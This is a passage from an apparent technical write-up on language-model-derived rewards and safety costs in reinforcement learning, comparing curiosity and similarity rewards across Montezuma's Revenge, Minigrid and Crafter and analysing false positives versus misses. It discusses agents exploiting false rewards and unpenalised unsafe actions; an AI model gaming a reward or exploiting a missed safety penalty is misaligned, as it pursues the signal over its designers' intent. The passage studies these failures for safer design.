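| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Curiosity | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Corrected similarity | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
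| Curiosity and similarity | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Curiosity and corrected similarity | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

Agents did worse in all three games with the similarity reward than with no extra reward. To find out which errors were responsible, Huang and colleagues built a reward from the game's true subgoals and deliberately added errors. Small rewards in the wrong places did more harm than missing rewards at some subgoals. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) had reached the same conclusion by flipping rewards at random. In both experiments, the same error percentage can produce many more false rewards than missing ones, because unrewarded situations usually far outnumber rewarded ones. But real tasks have the same imbalance, so false rewards are likely to be the larger problem there too.

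Huang and colleagues' correction pays a reward only once, when similarity passes a high calibrated threshold, and reduces it for instructions that seem to be fulfilled too often:

$$r = \max\big(0,\; \mathbf{1}[\text{similarity} \ge \hat q] - p\big)$$

Here $\hat q$ is the threshold and $p$ is the share of recent steps at which the instruction appeared to be fulfilled. An instruction that matches at 30% of recent steps earns a reward of 0.7. The correction helped considerably in Minigrid and, together with curiosity, in *Montezuma's Revenge*. In Crafter, agents still did worse with it than with no similarity reward.

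*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for the asymmetry. Suppose a system generates many candidates and selects one that an imperfect judge approves. If a share $p$ of candidates is good, and the judge approves every good candidate and a share α of the bad ones, the chance of selecting a good candidate approaches

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,\alpha}$$

With $p$ = 0.5 and α = 0.2, this is 83%, no matter how many candidates the system generates. If the judge never approves a bad candidate, rejecting good ones only slows the search.

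*TinyV* (2025) proves that language models learn less from each training step when a checker marks correct answers as wrong. But false rewards don't always ruin training. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) reports that agents trained only on image-text rewards also improved on the true reward, with no sign that they exploited the errors within their training budget. An agent trained for longer might find more false rewards.

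A false positive in a reward signal rewards the wrong behaviour, so the agent repeats it. In a safety cost, a false positive discourages harmless behaviour. The agent can instead exploit a miss, because the unsafe action then goes unpenalised. The finding that false positives do more harm than misses in rewards therefore suggests that the reverse is true for safety costs.

A designer should therefore not apply corrections made for rewards to costs unchanged. *VLAW* (2026), for example, uses a vision-language model to judge whether a robot has succeeded. The model's yes-or-no answers were too optimistic, so *VLAW* accepts a success only if the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8. On 40 trajectories labelled by hand, this greatly reduced false positives. The same threshold for "yes, this is dangerous" would miss more dangerous cases. Huang and colleagues' reduction for frequent matches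 would also be harmful in a cost, because the more often the agent broke a rule, the smaller the penalty for each violation would be.

False alarms can still cause danger when they flag an action that would make things safer. If a system flags "turn off stove" because it resembles "turn on stove", the agent learns to leave a lit stove alone. Where a match with the hint exempts a command from the penalty, as in the simple formula for IBM's system, wrongly matching "turn up stove" has the same effect as a miss. The designer has to work out which errors encourage unsafe behaviour before deciding whether to raise or lower the threshold.

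Giving the agent a hint as an extra input keeps matching errors out of the reward and the cost. In *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations*, Jain and Grossmann (2025) had a language model suggest an action every few steps, and the agent could follow or ignore it. In a sample of 30 suggestions, 73% matched the best action. On the hardest of three navigation tasks, agents with suggestions succeeded 29.5% of the time, compared with 17.2% without them and 42.1% with perfect suggestions. The agents evidently benefited even though the suggestions were often wrong. But an agent learns to ignore a bad suggestion only if following it lowers the return. If a wrong safety hint leads to a fire that the cost function doesn't record, training won't teach the agent to ignore that hint.
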